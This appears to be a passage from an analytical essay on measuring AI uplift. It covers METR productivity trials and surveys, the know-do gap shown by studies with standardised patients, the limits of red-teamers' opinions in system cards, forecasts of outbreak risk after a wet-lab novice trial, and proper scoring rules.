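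The main difficulty was that developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, perhaps also because METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks he thought would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. METR concludes that its estimates are probably too low, because the missing tasks are those where AI would have helped most.

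That conclusion relies partly on the kind of judgement that was wrong in the first trial. If developers are poor at predicting how much time AI will save them, the tasks they held back may not be the ones where it would save the most. Assuming that they are is still reasonable, since a tenfold difference is easier to notice than a 20% one. But other uplift trials will face the same selection problem, because as more people come to depend on AI, fewer will agree to join a control group without it, and those who do will be less typical.

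In a survey published in May, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much they gained from using AI. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but estimated that the value of the work had increased only 1.4 to 2 times. Both answers can be true, since a researcher might use AI to build a dashboard in an hour instead of a day when the project barely needed one. Anyone asking novices about AI's help with a dangerous task should also distinguish speed from value, because a chatbot could help someone write plans ten times faster without bringing them any closer to carrying one out.

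The respondents' answers were broadly consistent with one another, but that does not show they were accurate. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. The earlier trial may have taught them to be cautious, or made them too cautious, or their work may have been different. METR also examined the seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could see public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so the sample may contain an unusual share of enthusiasts.

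Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, found a similar pattern across research on coding assistants. Positive effects were more common when researchers reported people's perceptions than when they used objective measures or statistical tests. The studies differ in their tasks and participants, and use 187 measures of productivity, so the pattern does not show how much people overestimate the effects. Becker and colleagues' trial is better evidence on that because it compares people's beliefs about their speed with their own measured times.

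### What practitioners say and what they do

Interviews about a task raise a related problem, since a person may describe the correct procedure but follow a different one. Health researchers measure this gap with standardised patients, actors trained to visit clinics and describe the same illness to every practitioner. The practitioners don't know which visitors are actors. Researchers also give each practitioner a vignette, an invented case to talk through in an interview, and compare the answers with what the practitioner did for the actor.

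Mohanan, Vera-Hernández and colleagues (2015), in *The Know-Do Gap in Quality of Health Care*, compared what 340 practitioners in rural Bihar, India, said they would do in a vignette with what they did when an actor visited them. The actor played a father whose sick two-year-old was at home. For a child with simple diarrhoea, who needed only rehydration salts and fluids, 20.9% of practitioners chose potentially harmful treatment in the vignette and 71.9% did so with the actor.

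Comparing the 20.9% with the 71.9% is slightly misleading, because the 20.9% covers only practitioners who offered unnecessary drugs without the salts. Another 68.8% named the salts but added other unnecessary treatments. If the 71.9% uses the same definition, much of the gap comes from practitioners who mentioned the salts in an interview but left them out when facing a father in person. Even within the interview, 12.6% said they had not prescribed antibiotics when they had.

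For pneumonia, practitioners did slightly better in practice than in the interviews. Only 8.8% of them chose the correct treatment in the vignette, but 13.0% gave it to the actor. Practitioners with higher vignette scores did better with the actors on diarrhoea, but not on pneumonia. An interview may therefore help identify the better practitioners for one condition but not for another that the same people treat.

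Four in five of the practitioners had no medical degree, so the study does not test highly trained experts. But other studies have found similar gaps. *Lessons on the quality of tuberculosis diagnosis from standardized patients* describes studies in which providers used a chest X-ray or sputum test more often in vignettes than with actors presenting the same case. The difference was 47 percentage points in China and 62 in Delhi. *Use of standardised patients for healthcare quality research*, a review, reports that most such studies find this gap.

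An evaluator who interviews one of these providers would record a test that many patients never receive. If patients sometimes recover without it, the test is not the barrier that the interview suggests. This error is the opposite of the omissions surgeons make when they teach, and asking more questions may make it worse, because each question invites the provider to recite what he should do. Watching him work only partly solves the problem, because practitioners may behave differently when they know they are being watched. Mohanan and colleagues sent actors unannounced for this reason.

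These gaps would not be the same size for a novice attempting a dangerous task. A busy practitioner can skip a question and still be paid, but a novice who skips an essential step fails, so a gap between what he knows and what he does is more likely to come from a lack of skill than a lack of effort.

People also judge their own general ability rather poorly. *Do People Have Insight Into Their Abilities?* (Ethan Zell and Zlatan Krizan, 2014) combined 22 meta-analyses and found an average correlation of 0.29 between self-rated and measured ability. If both follow a bell curve, the person with the higher self-rating in a pair is the more able one about 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation was higher for specific skills and for familiar or simple tasks. This is a reason to test participants' skill with AI at recruitment instead of asking them to rate it.

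### What red-teamers can tell a developer

Developers also use expert red-teaming, in which specialists probe a model as an attacker might and say how much it helped. Developers often summarise these opinions in the model's system card. An opinion of this kind usually combines the observation that the model gave a particular answer to a particular question with a forecast that a less knowledgeable person would have obtained the same answer, recognised it as right and used it successfully. Another specialist can check the observation.

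A specialist's forecast of how much a model would help a novice could be too high or too low. She asks clear questions and ignores bad advice, so she may get much more out of the model than a novice would. In the wet-lab trial, novices followed wrong recommendations about molecular cloning that an experienced cloner would probably have rejected. But a specialist learns little from an answer she already knew, and may call the model unhelpful when it would have saved a beginner weeks. She rarely finds out afterwards which mistake she made. Her opinion is also hard to interpret as a measure of uplift unless she says what she is comparing the model with, because "very helpful" could mean better than a search engine or only better than last year's model.

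METR notes that Anthropic's system cards for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 reported surveys of fewer than 20 people about AI and productivity, and that the card for Claude Mythos reported a poll of 130. The larger poll reduces random error, but not an error that everybody shares. In Becker and colleagues' trial, for example, the developers and 88 outside experts expected on average that AI would save time, and it did not. METR suggests prioritizing surveys of managers or productivity researchers over surveys of the workers themselves. Managers and researchers have less reason to confuse ease with speed, though nobody has yet shown that they estimate the gain more accurately.

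Red-teamers are more useful for finding the particular ways a model's help succeeds or fails than for estimating overall uplift. If a specialist catches a model inventing a button on a piece of equipment, that finding is valid even if her forecasts are poor. She can also say which wrong answers would ruin an attempt and which a beginner would notice at once. A system card that listed such findings on a harmless surrogate task would give outsiders more to check than a rating of overall uplift.

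Experts may also be able to rank obstacles that they cannot measure. The developers in METR's trial put their tasks in roughly the right order of length, although they misjudged AI's effect on them. But they were ranking their own work, whereas the designers of the wet-lab trial were planning for other people, and their simulations put molecular cloning and cell culture in the wrong order of difficulty. An expert's ranking is a good way to decide what to test first, but it then has to be checked against how beginners perform.

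### From trial results to estimates of risk

Parry and colleagues also asked their forecasters what the trial meant for the danger to the public. The forecasters estimated the probability that in 2028 people would cause, by accident or on purpose, an outbreak that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. The median answer was 0.3%, and the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. The 15 people who had predicted the trial best gave a median of 0.18%, with a similarly wide spread.

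Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again after learning the results. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell to 0.2%. This small change is reasonable because a trial of chatbots from 2025 provides little evidence about those of 2028. The range of answers also narrowed, which Parry and colleagues regard as growing consensus. But the forecasters had seen one another's answers as well as the trial results, and people can move towards the group without becoming more accurate.

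The forecasters also estimated the risk if a repeat of the trial in 2026 found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without. Their median estimate rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. If half of the participants succeeded, the median was 1.3%.

These answers are close to what a simple calculation gives. Suppose 0.1 of the 0.3 percentage points comes from people whose success depends on the skills in the trial, and the other 0.2 comes from laboratory accidents, skilled groups and other sources. If success rises from 5% to 25%, the total becomes 0.2 + (5 × 0.1) = 0.7%. If it rises to 50%, the total becomes 0.2 + (10 × 0.1) = 1.2%. The forecasters may have reasoned quite differently, but this breakdown shows which assumptions they would have to defend. Someone who thinks novices account for most of the risk should expect it to rise almost fivefold in the first case, while someone who thinks few novices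 would ever try should expect little change.

If one expert puts the yearly risk of an outbreak at 0.1% and another at 1%, no trial can settle which is right. Waiting would not help much either, because a year without an outbreak is almost equally likely under both estimates. About 250 such years would be needed to shift the odds between them by a factor of ten. Such estimates can show which assumptions a decision depends on, but the accuracy of the final number remains untested.

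### Recording and scoring the forecasts

Forecasts about novices are much easier to test if people record them before the results arrive. Righetti writes in his post for METR that the recorded predictions gave the wet-lab team a useful point of reference. Without them, a specialist could have seen the 5.2% and claimed to have expected it.

The questions should cover each part of the judgement separately. For example, a phlebotomist could forecast how many beginners will manage each step of a blood draw on a practice arm.

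| | Her forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tie the tourniquet | 95% | 90% |
| Find the vein | 80% | 55% |
| Enter the vein | 75% | 40% |
| Fill the tubes | 90% | 85% |

The expert ranked the steps perfectly. But if the steps are independent, her figures imply that about 51% of beginners will complete the whole procedure, and only about 17% do. An evaluator who asked her only for the total would conclude that her judgement was poor and miss her accurate ranking. An evaluator who has the ranking could use it to decide which steps to study and take the success rates from a pilot.

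The reward for a good forecast also matters. A scoring rule is proper if people do best, on average, by reporting what they believe. A common one for percentages is the squared error, so that missing by 20 points costs four times as much as missing by 10. Becker and colleagues paid most of their outside experts up to $50 on this principle, for predicting the ratio of the time taken without AI to the time taken with it. The true ratio was about 0.84 (1 ÷ 1.19). Somebody who expected a 39% saving would have guessed about 1.64 (1 ÷ 0.61), missed by 0.80 and received 50 × (1 − 0.80²), or about $18. An expert who got even the direction of the effect wrong would therefore have kept more than a third of the money. (Nobody could earn less than zero, which, as Becker and colleagues acknowledge, made the rule slightly improper.)

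Calibration questions have answers that the evaluator knows and the forecaster does not. A forecaster who says she is 90% sure of each of ten answers should get about nine right. An evaluator who distrusted anyone with seven or fewer right would catch about 62% of forecasters whose true rate is 70%, but would also wrongly distrust about 7% of those whose true rate is 90%. The questions have to resemble the forecasts the evaluator needs. A virologist who is well calibrated about viruses may still be badly calibrated about how beginners perform, so it would be better to ask her to predict the results of unpublished trials in which beginners attempt harmless tasks. The evaluator could ask people who recently learned the work the same questions, to see whether Hinds's finding about moderate experience holds for them.

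The forecasters have already recorded predictions for repeats of the wet-lab trial. After learning the first result, their median forecast for success with AI was 7% in 2026, rising to 11% in 2030. The middle half of the 2026 forecasts lay between 6% and 7.5%, which is remarkably close agreement given that the same people's forecasts had been very inaccurate a few months before and that newer models avoid some of the old ones' mistakes. If a repeat found 25%, it would show that they had adjusted too much to a single trial. But a repeat of the same size could not reliably distinguish 7% from 11%, because even if the true rate were 7%, anywhere from one to ten of the 77 novices might finish.
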